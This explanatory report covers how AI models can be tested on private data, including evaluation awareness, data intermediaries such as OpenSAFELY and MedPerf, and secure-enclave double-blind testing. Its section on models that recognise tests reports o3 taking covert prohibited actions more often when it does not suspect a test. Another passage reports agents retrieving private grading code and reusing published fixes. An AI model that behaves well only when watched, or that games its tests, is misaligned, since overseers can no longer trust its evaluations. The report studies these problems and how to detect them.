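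Ownership can raise similar doubts about SWE-Bench Pro. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both the public and private rankings in September 2026. There is no public evidence that Meta saw the private tasks, and the model scored ten points lower on them than on the public ones, which suggests it had no great advantage. Outsiders would still find the result easier to trust if a body with no financial ties to any developer held the tasks.

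The industry consortium MLCommons rotates prompts to protect AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to requests for harmful content. MINT reports that MLCommons runs the test privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts to replace those that too many developers' servers have processed. An outside auditor has since tested Google's Gemini on some of the unused prompts, inside a secure enclave.

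Rotating the prompts makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose five models give unsafe replies to 4% of the old prompts and 6% of the new ones. The new prompts may be harder, or the models may have trained on the old ones. MLCommons could separate these explanations by running both sets on downloadable models that came out before anyone used the old prompts. Those models cannot have trained on either set, so a gap would mean the new prompts are harder. Running the models on MLCommons' own computers would keep the new prompts away from developers.

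### Models that recognise a test

A model that has never seen a test's questions may still be able to tell testing from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters most for tests of honesty and obedience, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on whether o3 behaves differently when it suspects a test. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, which are prohibited actions done in secret. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of testing therefore reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them.

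One response is to make tests look more like ordinary work. An AI may recognise a test if it involves an invented company with five tidy files and an obvious temptation to steal money. A real company's files contain duplicated spreadsheets, half-finished code and emails that contradict one another, and few developers or auditors could invent these convincingly. An insurer could lend an auditor old claims files, or a software firm could provide a copy of its code and a list of jobs its staff had done.

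To use this material, the auditor has to remove customers' names, and crude replacements such as "Customer A" may look artificial. The auditor also has to build an imitation of the payment system so that an agent under test does not send real payments or delete real records, and the model may recognise the imitation.

Apollo argues instead for deeper access to the model. An auditor who sees only replies cannot tell whether a realistic test has fooled the model. Even the model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

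Apollo wants outside evaluators to have at least:

- the model's unedited reasoning;
- its internal activity during a test;
- the ability to train it further;
- versions with fewer safeguards.

Apollo wants outsiders to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested whenever the developer can do so in its own tests. Apollo evaluates models for developers and would benefit from this access, but the experiments support its main point. Editing o3's reasoning and suppressing a pattern inside Mythos Preview both required more access than an ordinary chat window gives.

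Its further claim, that evaluators should assume awareness materially affects every black-box test, goes beyond these results. Many tests measure what a model can do, and a model that recognises a mathematics exam may have no reason to answer differently. Suppressing awareness also alters the model, so some of the change in its behaviour could be a side effect.

Apollo's figures do not include a comparison between invented material and real documents, so they do not show how much a deployer's files would help. An auditor could test this directly by giving a model the same job twice, once with invented files and once with real ones, and comparing both its behaviour and its internal signs of awareness. The auditor would need files from a deployer and access from the developer. If the signs were just as common with the real files, there would be little reason to ask an insurer to take the privacy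 risk of lending them.

### Keeping the answers from the model

An AI agent may look for a test's answers while taking it. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents retrieved private grading code in July 2026. Published answers are even easier to find. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro relied on retrieving an existing fix.

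Private code helps because the agent cannot find a published fix for it. The tester still has to keep the answer key and the scoring program on a separate system the agent cannot reach, and should read the test records before accepting a high score. These precautions also protect whoever supplied the material. A start-up that lends its code for a test needs to know that the agent cannot send it elsewhere and that the developer will not train on it.

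## Data intermediaries and evidence of what happens after deployment

Reserved tests and realistic files help an auditor find out how a model behaves, but not what later happens to the people who use it. A chatbot's developer has the conversations, but if a user goes into hospital, drops out of school, loses a job or defaults on a loan, a clinic, school, employer or bank has the record. Those organisations rarely know what the chatbot said, so neither side can connect the conversation with the outcome.

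### What chat logs can and cannot show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of distress in a given week. The last column of the table applies these percentages to 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's figure at the time. Some users belong in more than one row.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
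|---|---|---|
| A mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Chat logs are good evidence of what users write and how the model replies. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

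OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot because such conversations are rare. Suppose that 0.05% of users really have an emergency related to psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would produce an estimate of 0.07%, which is 40% too high.

Even with a perfect detector, OpenAI would not know what happened to users afterward. A user who stops writing may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died. OpenAI also cannot tell from its logs whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse, since people had psychotic episodes long before chatbots existed. To find out, a researcher would need health records for ChatGPT users and for similar people who don't use it.

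### Forms of data intermediary

Several kinds of organisation could bring such records together. They differ in who decides how people may use the data, what the decision-makers owe the people it describes, and where the data is stored.

| Form | Who decides | Who owes a duty to whom | Where the data sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust's written terms | Trustees owe loyalty to the beneficiaries, usually the people who contributed data | With the trust, or with the original holder under the trust's rules |
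| Data cooperative | Members, through votes and an elected board | The board answers to the cooperative and its members | Usually in members' accounts on the cooperative's system |
| Trusted research environment | The body legally responsible for the data, which approves each project | That body owes patients confidentiality and lawful handling | In a secure system that researchers use remotely |
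| Data-donation project | Each participant, who chooses whether to give a copy | Researchers must keep to the consent terms and ethics rules | With the research team |

A data trust differs from other data intermediaries because its trustee has a duty of loyalty and must put the beneficiaries' interests first. A hospital that runs a research environment, for example, only has to handle the data lawfully and may have interests of its own. However, people use "data trust" loosely for many arrangements without trustees.

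MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, is an example of the second form. Its members keep health data in personal accounts and decide study by study whether to share the data.

Data donation needs the least cooperation from a developer, because European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and ChatGPT lets users export their history. Dutch researchers built a tool called Port that opens the exported file on the participant's own computer, extracts only what the study needs and shows it to the participant before sending anything. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and collected about a million of them. Neither method shows researchers what happened as a result of the conversations.

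### OpenSAFELY: sending code to health records

OpenSAFELY is a trusted research environment that lets researchers analyse English GP records without seeing any patient's record. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed it on behalf of NHS England during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, report that it covers more than 99% of England's population. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS (now part of Optum), the companies that supply GPs' record software, and the platform links them there to hospital activity, deaths and disease registries. A project works like this:

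1. The researchers apply, and NHS England decides whether to approve the project.
2. They write their analysis code using dummy data, which are random records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. They submit the code, and the platform runs it on the real records. A public log keeps every line of code that anyone has run.
4. The researchers view the resulting tables and graphs inside the secure system. They remove small counts and round the rest.
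5. Two trained checkers examine the results before release. Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) says that most requests take less than seven days.
6. The researchers publish their code with their results, or within 12 months of first running it on real data.

Even a rounded total can reveal a small count almost exactly. OpenSAFELY used to remove counts of five or fewer and round the others to the nearest five, so a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* raised the cut-off to seven, so the smallest published number is now 10, which could mean anything from 8 to 12.

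The study that introduced the platform, *OpenSAFELY* (2020), linked the records of 17,278,392 adults to 10,926 COVID-19-related deaths. After adjustment for other factors, Black people's risk of death was 48% higher than white people's, and South Asian people's was 45% higher. A later study, *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic*, covered 57 million patients. Its researchers wrote their code once, ran it separately at TPP and EMIS, and combined the summary results. By spring 2026, according to OpenSAFELY (2026), analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects.

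An auditor could use the same procedure to check an AI tool. If GPs' records included a tool's cancer-risk scores, for example, the auditor could compare the scores with later diagnoses in each ethnic group. The developer would not see the records, and anyone could inspect the auditor's code.

Some of the privacy rules would hinder an auditor. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (2025) forbids results that identify a GP practice or a local authority, so an auditor could not report that a tool had failed at one named surgery. The database leaves out doctors' free-text notes, where a GP would probably mention a patient's chatbot use. NHS England also chooses the projects and might be slow to approve an audit of a tool it had bought.

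Until 2026 OpenSAFELY accepted only COVID-19 research. Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced the first applications on other subjects, at a charge of £25,000 per project. The wider service is a pilot that runs until 31 March 2027. To take part, each GP practice has to instruct its software supplier (NHS England's letter to practices, *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025)). By January 2026 more than 80% of practices had agreed.

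OpenSAFELY has support from medConfidential, a privacy campaign that often criticises NHS data projects. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) complains that other projects work around patients' choices and that some people treat AI as an excuse to do so. The campaign's support for OpenSAFELY suggests that an intermediary's design can win over people who would oppose handing the same records to researchers.

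### MedPerf: sending models to hospitals

MedPerf tests medical AI models at the hospitals that hold the data. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate chatbot test, runs it. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe the procedure:

1. A committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' groups, defines the medical task and how to score it.
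2. Each hospital uses the committee's software to put its data into a standard format, and its experts label the correct answers.
3. Each developer packages its model so that it will run on a hospital's computers.
4. The hospital downloads the model, runs it on its own patients' data and calculates the scores.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. The patient data stay where they are.

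MedPerf's largest published test, in 2022, concerned brain tumours. Models had to outline the parts of a tumour on MRI scans, and hospitals compared the outlines with experts' using a measure called the Dice score:

Dice score = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area of the model's outline + area of the expert's outline)

If each outline covers 100 units and they share 83, the score is 166/200, or 0.83. That is about the average agreement between two human experts on this task.

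*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid et al., 2025) reports results for 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but all the leading models did worse at certain hospitals. Scores varied more between hospitals than between the best models. Some of the failures were at hospitals whose scans had been in the training data, so unfamiliar equipment or patients cannot fully explain them.

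Setting up the software across all the test sites took several weeks of emails and video calls. Five institutions could run only some of the models, partly because of incompatible graphics processors.

Some hospitals later agreed to share their scans with the organisers, who checked the labels for 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Removing those cases made little difference to the results. The organisers could check the labels only because these hospitals shared their scans. When a hospital does not, a developer whose model scores badly has to trust that the hospital's labels are right.

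MedPerf's original design protects patients better than it protects developers, because each hospital receives a copy of the model. A version released in August 2026 addresses this with confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves to hide the data and the model from everyone involved. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that this version runs on Google's machines and that neither the hospitals nor Google can see the model's code or the scans during a test. In exchange, hospitals give up processing the data on their own computers.

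Mitchell also reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another, a gap that a single overall figure could hide.

Later work has involved more hospitals, and MLCommons counted 51 institutions in a second brain-tumour study by August 2024. But all these tests compare a model's output with an expert's label, and none measures whether patients lived longer because a hospital used the model. Karargyris and colleagues also acknowledge that hospitals may bear more of the risk of sharing data than developers and get less of the benefit, which helps explain why hospitals need persuading.

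### An illustration: linking chatbot use to health outcomes

OpenSAFELY has outcomes but no chatbot records, and data-donation projects have the reverse. The following hypothetical example shows how an intermediary could link the two kinds of data.

Suppose a public body in England wants to know whether a chatbot's replies to people in distress affect their chance of needing emergency psychiatric care.

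1. The body recruits adult chatbot users, who give separate consent for the use of their chat history and their health records.
2. Each participant exports their chat history. Software on their own device reduces it to a few measures, such as hours of use per week and signs of distress, so that no researcher reads the conversations.
3. The developer supplies a record of which version of the model answered and which safeguards were active.
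4. The intermediary matches this information to health records, using a code in place of each person's name.
5. Auditors submit their analysis code, and only checked totals leave the system.

Some of the health data is becoming available to researchers. Joanne Walker, writing for the publisher Becaris, reports that the British government has directed NHS England to supply GP records to approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent. OpenSAFELY is also adding records from NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's psychological treatment programme for adults. The Bennett Institute's *Creating a new patient and public involvement (PPI) group* (2026) describes plans for a group of about 12 people, all of whom have used the programme, to help shape that research. Neither scheme includes chatbot records.

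Consent would be difficult even with willing volunteers. Chat histories contain secrets about friends and relatives who have not consented. A person in a psychotic episode may not be able to give valid consent, so the study would have to recruit people while they were well and let them withdraw later.

Few participants would have the outcomes that matter most. If 100,000 adults took part and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% held for them, 150 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If 4% of them needed emergency care within a month, there would be six cases, too few to release under OpenSAFELY's rules. The study could combine data from many weeks, but studying rare harms would still require a very large group of volunteers.

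Selection bias arises if the people who take part differ from those who don't. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 heavy users have a crisis, compared with 1% of 10,000 light users. Researchers recruit afterwards, and a quarter of the heavy users who had a crisis agree to take part, compared with half of everyone else. The volunteers then include 50 crises among 4,950 heavy users and 50 among 5,000 light users. Both rates are about 1%, which hides the real difference. Recruiting before any crisis occurs would reduce this problem, though people might still drop out as they became ill.

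Confounding could push the result the other way. People may use a chatbot more because they are already unwell. Researchers could adjust for earlier diagnoses, but health records miss many people who never sought treatment.

Random variation would again give a better comparison. The developer could give an update to a randomly chosen half of its users first, but it would then have to tell the intermediary which users got it first. OpenAI also redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models, which a user's exported history may not show. The study therefore needs the developer's usage data as well as the health records, and a developer that expected unfavorable results could refuse to supply the usage data.

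### European rules on intermediaries and researcher access

European Union law has rules for both halves of such a project, though they were not written with chatbots in mind. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers three kinds of arrangement:

- Public bodies may let others reuse protected data, such as confidential statistics, under conditions that preserve the protection.
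- Data intermediation services, which include data cooperatives, connect people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. They must notify a national authority, and they may not exploit the data for their own purposes.
- Data altruism organisations are non-profits that collect data people give for purposes of general interest, such as medical research. They can register to use an official label.

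The Act regulates organisations that share data but does not oblige a clinic, bank or employer to share any. Few organisations have taken up the altruism label. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the Act, move a simplified version of its rules into the Data Act, and make registration voluntary for intermediaries. The current rules apply until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a replacement.

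Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is stronger, because it can compel a company to provide data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request internal data to study systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The regulator then formally requests the data from the company. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

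This could supply the developer's half of the linkage study, but only for a designated service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company that its service has been designated, not when the service passes the threshold. Companies may also resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

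A third law, the European Health Data Space regulation, will require hospitals and other holders of health data, including data on outcomes, to make it available to applicants with a permit from a public body. Most of its rules on research apply from March 2029. The permitted purposes include testing and evaluating AI systems, and patients will be able to opt out. Courts, schools, employers and banks have no equivalent duty to share data.

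### Why many data trusts stalled

Data trusts attracted much official interest around 2018 and 2019. The UK government supported three pilots by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city services in Greenwich. The pilots produced designs and lessons but no lasting trust. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed an "Urban Data Trust" to oversee information from sensors in a new waterfront district. Critics objected that the company was designing its own overseer. Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust in 2019 and the project in 2020.

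Part of the difficulty is legal. A traditional trust holds property, and English law does not generally treat information as property. A data trust can instead hold rights over data, but lawyers disagree about how far people can hand their data-protection rights to a trustee. A trust also has to pay for staff and security before anyone is ready to pay for its services, and the organisation that already has the data must agree to give up some control, usually while remaining liable for any leak.

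OpenSAFELY and MedPerf avoided much of this. They began with a specific task and left the data with its existing holders, so neither had to persuade millions of people to join a new institution. The pandemic also gave OpenSAFELY an urgent purpose and public funding.

They are not guaranteed to last, however. In January 2026, OpenSAFELY and NHS England were hurrying to renew their service contract, which was due to expire that November, according to notes from a meeting of OpenSAFELY's oversight board (OpenSAFELY, 2026). GP practices in England are legally responsible for their own patients' records, but Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, warns of a proposal to shift control from clinicians to politicians. Patients might trust that arrangement less.

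### Data consortia that bargain for safety information

Data holders could also use their data as leverage. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li argue that people who produce information, such as journalists and researchers, should negotiate with AI companies as a group. In return for licensing its members' data, a consortium might demand safety information, such as incident reports and usage records, or the right to test each new model.

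Suppose 20 hospitals have similar collections of scans, and a developer needs scans from any 15 of them to train a good model. The developer can do without any one hospital, so no hospital acting alone can insist on safety terms. If all 20 negotiate together, the developer gets no scans until it reaches an agreement.

This leverage disappears if the developer can use public data or generate its own. Competition law may treat joint bargaining by independent organisations as a cartel, unless legislators create an exemption. The hospitals might prefer a higher fee to better safety information, since many of those who would benefit from the information are patients elsewhere. They would also need to keep some scans out of the deal for a reserved test.

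## How a private model can be tested on private data

Hospitals that reserve some scans as a secret test still have to run a developer's model on them. If they send the scans to the developer, the test is no longer secret, but if the developer sends them its model, it risks losing control of a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Several techniques let the two sides run an agreed calculation and receive the answer without exchanging the model or the scans. These techniques differ in what they hide, how expensive they are to run and whom both sides still have to trust.

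### The five parts of structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) named this aim structured transparency. It means arranging an information flow so that people can get answers to agreed questions and learn nothing else. The aim is much older than computers. A secret ballot produces a total without showing how anyone voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

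Handing over a copy of the information usually fails this standard. The recipient can keep the copy and use it for something else, and cannot easily tell whether the sender altered it. The copy also tends to contain more than the recipient needs, just as a driver's licence shown to prove someone's age also shows their height and eye colour.

The framework has five parts. The table gives the paper's own comparison with sending a letter, and then an application to AI testing.

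| Part | What it provides | In a letter | In a test of a private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without reading it | The envelope | The evaluator cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot read the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the inputs | Leaving sensitive details out | A published error rate does not expose any one patient |
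| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from | The signature | The evaluator can check that the weights belong to the model customers use |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the calculation ran as agreed | A wax seal | Both sides can check that the agreed test produced the score |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake knows who can change the rules | A safe with a combination lock | No code runs until both sides approve it |

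The more of a model a developer keeps private, the harder it is for an evaluator to confirm that the developer supplied the right one.

A neutral overseer with access to both the model and the data could run the test for both sides. But the overseer would know more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so it would need an overseer of its own. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

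*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests combining input privacy with output verification. An auditor could then confirm that a test ran correctly while learning only its result, which leaves the auditor with little to misuse. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because someone still has to vouch for the hardware and software that do the checking.

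### Methods compared

Seven methods cover most current practice and proposals.

| Method | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging contract | Every question and reply, at least briefly | The replies | Legal work | The evaluator cannot check that the developer kept no copy |
| Trusted escrow body | The agreed result | The agreed result | Secure computers and staff | One organisation holds both sides' secrets |
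| Hashed answers | The questions and its own model's answers | The score the developer reports | Writing questions that have one exact answer | The questions are exposed, and people can guess short answers |
| Remote queries | The evaluator's code | The approved results | Preparing data and reviewing each request | The company can refuse a question |
| Multi-party computation | The agreed result | The agreed result | Heavy message traffic; slow for large models | Participants can secretly pool their pieces |
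| Zero-knowledge proof | The whole test, in current designs | The result and a proof | Far more computing than the test itself | Current designs do not hide the questions |
| Secure enclave | The agreed result and any code opened for review | The agreed result and any code opened for review | Special chips and long code reviews | Everyone relies on the chip maker and on sound software |

Under a no-logging contract, the developer receives the questions in readable form and promises not to keep them. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. That may be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers apply their zero-retention options to outside evaluations.

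Promises not to retain data have failed elsewhere. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers in November 2026 and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites evidence from the security firm Dragos that some of the affected requests were marked for zero data retention. None of this shows that a leading developer has kept an auditor's questions.

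A trusted escrow body would take the model from the developer and the questions from the evaluator, run the test on its own computers, report the result and delete everything. This needs no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulty because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. A body that held several developers' weights would also be an attractive target for thieves. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights in order to protect a test.

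**Hashed answers.** A hash function turns text into a short code that is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes using hashes to test models on dangerous subjects. Experts write questions, and the auditor sends them to the developer with a hash of each correct answer. The developer hashes the model's answers and counts the matches, without receiving an answer key.

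Hashing protects long, unpredictable answers best. If an answer is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the developer can hash all 1,000 and see which one matches. A deliberately slow hash function helps, but even at one second per guess, a computer could try a million possibilities in less than 12 days. An answer also has to match exactly, so "5 mg" and "5 milligrams" count as different answers unless the auditor fixes the format in advance.

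Two further problems matter more for weapons research. A match confirms to the developer that the model's answer is right, so the better the model does, the more of the answer key the developer learns. The questions can also be dangerous, because someone who reads a question about which of four changes would make a particular pathogen spread more easily can infer that one of the four probably would.

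### Remote queries and the Dailymotion pilot

With remote queries, the evaluator sends code to the company and gets back only the results. OpenSAFELY works in a similar way for English health records, except that NHS England approves its projects, whereas the company being examined approves the evaluator's.

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 trial at the French video platform Dailymotion. It was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of more than 120 governments, companies and civil society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand to deal with extremist content online. The trial used PySyft, OpenMined's free software for working with data that someone else holds, and ran as follows:

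1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the company's algorithm recommended it.
2. Dailymotion gave the outside researchers mock data with which to write and test their code.
3. The researchers proposed a question: did the algorithm give extra exposure to sexually suggestive videos? They submitted their code and an explanation of the method.
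4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data.
5. The researchers received the answer, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The researchers never saw the underlying data, so neither side needed an extensive legal review. This saved time, because legal agreements are one of the main things that slow outside research.

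The finding itself deserves less weight, because the researchers had to trust that Dailymotion had loaded complete and accurate records. The question also did not directly concern extremist content, which the coalition was formed to address. Beers and Toner point out that in every use of this system so far, the company could approve or refuse each question. A company that allows a question about suggestive videos may still refuse one about terrorist recruitment.

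Remote queries also expose the evaluator, because the company reads all the code and may learn what the evaluator is looking for. In this simple form, the evaluator has no secret questions to protect, so the method suits an audit of a company's records better than a reserved test.

### Calculating on data that nobody can read

The *Blind Justice* scheme checks a model against users' encrypted race data using multi-party computation, which splits each secret into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose three hospitals have counted 12, 7 and 20 patients harmed by a chatbot's advice, and want to know the total without revealing their own counts. Each hospital splits its count into three random-looking numbers, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

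| | Piece for hospital A | Piece for hospital B | Piece for hospital C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | −61 | 23 | 12 |
| Hospital B | −20 | 35 | −8 | 7 |
| Hospital C | 4 | 90 | −74 | 20 |
| Total of pieces received | 34 | 64 | −59 | 39 |

Each hospital announces only the total of its column. The three totals add up to 39, the right answer, and no hospital has learned another's count. But if two of them secretly shared their counts, they could subtract both from 39 to find the third.

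Addition takes little work, but multiplication requires the participants to exchange extra messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word. An alternative, homomorphic encryption, lets one computer calculate on data that stay encrypted. According to Bluemke and colleagues, this method needs fewer messages but a lot of computation, even for relatively simple tasks.

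*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a system that calculates on encrypted data so that an outside service can judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe without reading the user's task. An encrypted comparison of one 256-number description with 16 reference examples took 0.176 seconds on average. The encrypted decisions matched the unencrypted ones in all 760 records.

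A comparison of that size takes about 4,000 multiplications (256 × 16) if it multiplies the numbers in pairs. A small language model with a billion parameters needs about a billion multiplications per word, which would take around 12 hours at the same rate. Methods designed for language models are much faster than this rough estimate, but encrypted calculation is currently more practical for adding up outcomes or scoring short records than for running a leading model on thousands of questions.

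A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. For instance, a developer could prove that a particular model produced a score without showing the model's weights. But Bucknall and colleagues note that the two main proposals for auditing this way assume the developer can see the whole audit. The proofs would therefore stop a developer from faking a score, but not from training on the questions. They may be more useful after an audit, to show customers that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

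### How a secure enclave works

An enclave keeps both the model and the data private while running at close to normal speed. NVIDIA measured a slowdown of less than 5% on its H100 chips. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain how the protection works.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data if it inspects that memory.

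Users also need to know what software is inside, because a perfectly sealed enclave could contain a program that emails their data to a competitor. Attestation addresses this:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
2. The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a random number that the user has just supplied, which shows that the report is not an old one.
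3. The user compares the hashes with those of software the user has decided to trust.
4. If they match, the user sends the data through an encrypted channel that ends inside that enclave.

The comparison is most informative when anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program but not what the program does. One honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

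Enclaves were originally a way for one customer to keep secrets from a cloud company. They can also let two parties keep secrets from each other. For example, two millionaires can learn who is richer without revealing their bank balances if they both read a short public program that compares the numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and then enter their balances. Testing a private model on private data is harder because the developer and the evaluator may each need to bring code that contains trade secrets, so neither can read everything it is approving.

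*Double Blind Evals* proposes hiding parts of the code while restricting what those parts can do. Hidden code may use only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying blocks of numbers, and none of these functions can send data out of the enclave. An OpenMined program checks that the hidden code uses only listed functions. An evaluator can then approve a developer's secret method without understanding it, because the method cannot copy the questions elsewhere.

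This approach still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, because the chip's lowest-level software is not public and a manufacturer that conspired with the cloud company could defeat the protection. Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate concern. Miller describes two incidents in November 2026 at companies that sell private AI services built on enclaves. At Phala, attackers breached a server running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the enclave worked as intended, but an attacker exploited faulty software inside it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these services share. Volunteers had reviewed the NEAR AI system repeatedly and noted part of the weakness months earlier, but they did not discover how an attacker could get in.

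### The August 2026 double-blind test

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a test in which an outside evaluator ran secret questions on one of Google's private models. They called it "double-blind" because the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
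| Google Cloud | Supplied the enclave |
| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft, which handled the submission and approval of code |
| MLCommons | Supplied unused prompts from AILuminate, its chatbot safety test |
| AVERI | Ran and graded the test on MLCommons' prompts |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran a separate test with its own prompts, about harmful content in Singapore |

No model had ever processed the MLCommons prompts. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who include staff from all the partners, set out the procedure in seven steps:

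1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and testing code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed software report and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can supply a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
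5. Both sides upload their private material and code, with secret parts of the code hidden if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with evidence that the hidden parts use only functions on the agreed list, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it.

In AVERI's test, Google streamed the weights into the enclave and AVERI sent encrypted prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's replies, which its staff graded. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, and took no payment.

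The arrangement protects MLCommons better than an ordinary test through Google's servers would, because the prompts can be kept for later tests. But output privacy also applies to the report to Google. If AVERI told Google that the model failed mainly on a narrow type of request, Google would learn something about the test. AVERI has to balance helping Google fix a fault against keeping the test hard to prepare for.

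### What the double-blind test could not verify

The most important gap concerns Google's own code. Rebuilding Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from publicly available components would have taken too much engineering, so the system kept some proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The safeguard against hidden code sending the prompts out of the enclave therefore covered only part of the system.

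Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The operating system's source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process for building it, but they cannot reproduce an individual build exactly because the process uses private signing keys.

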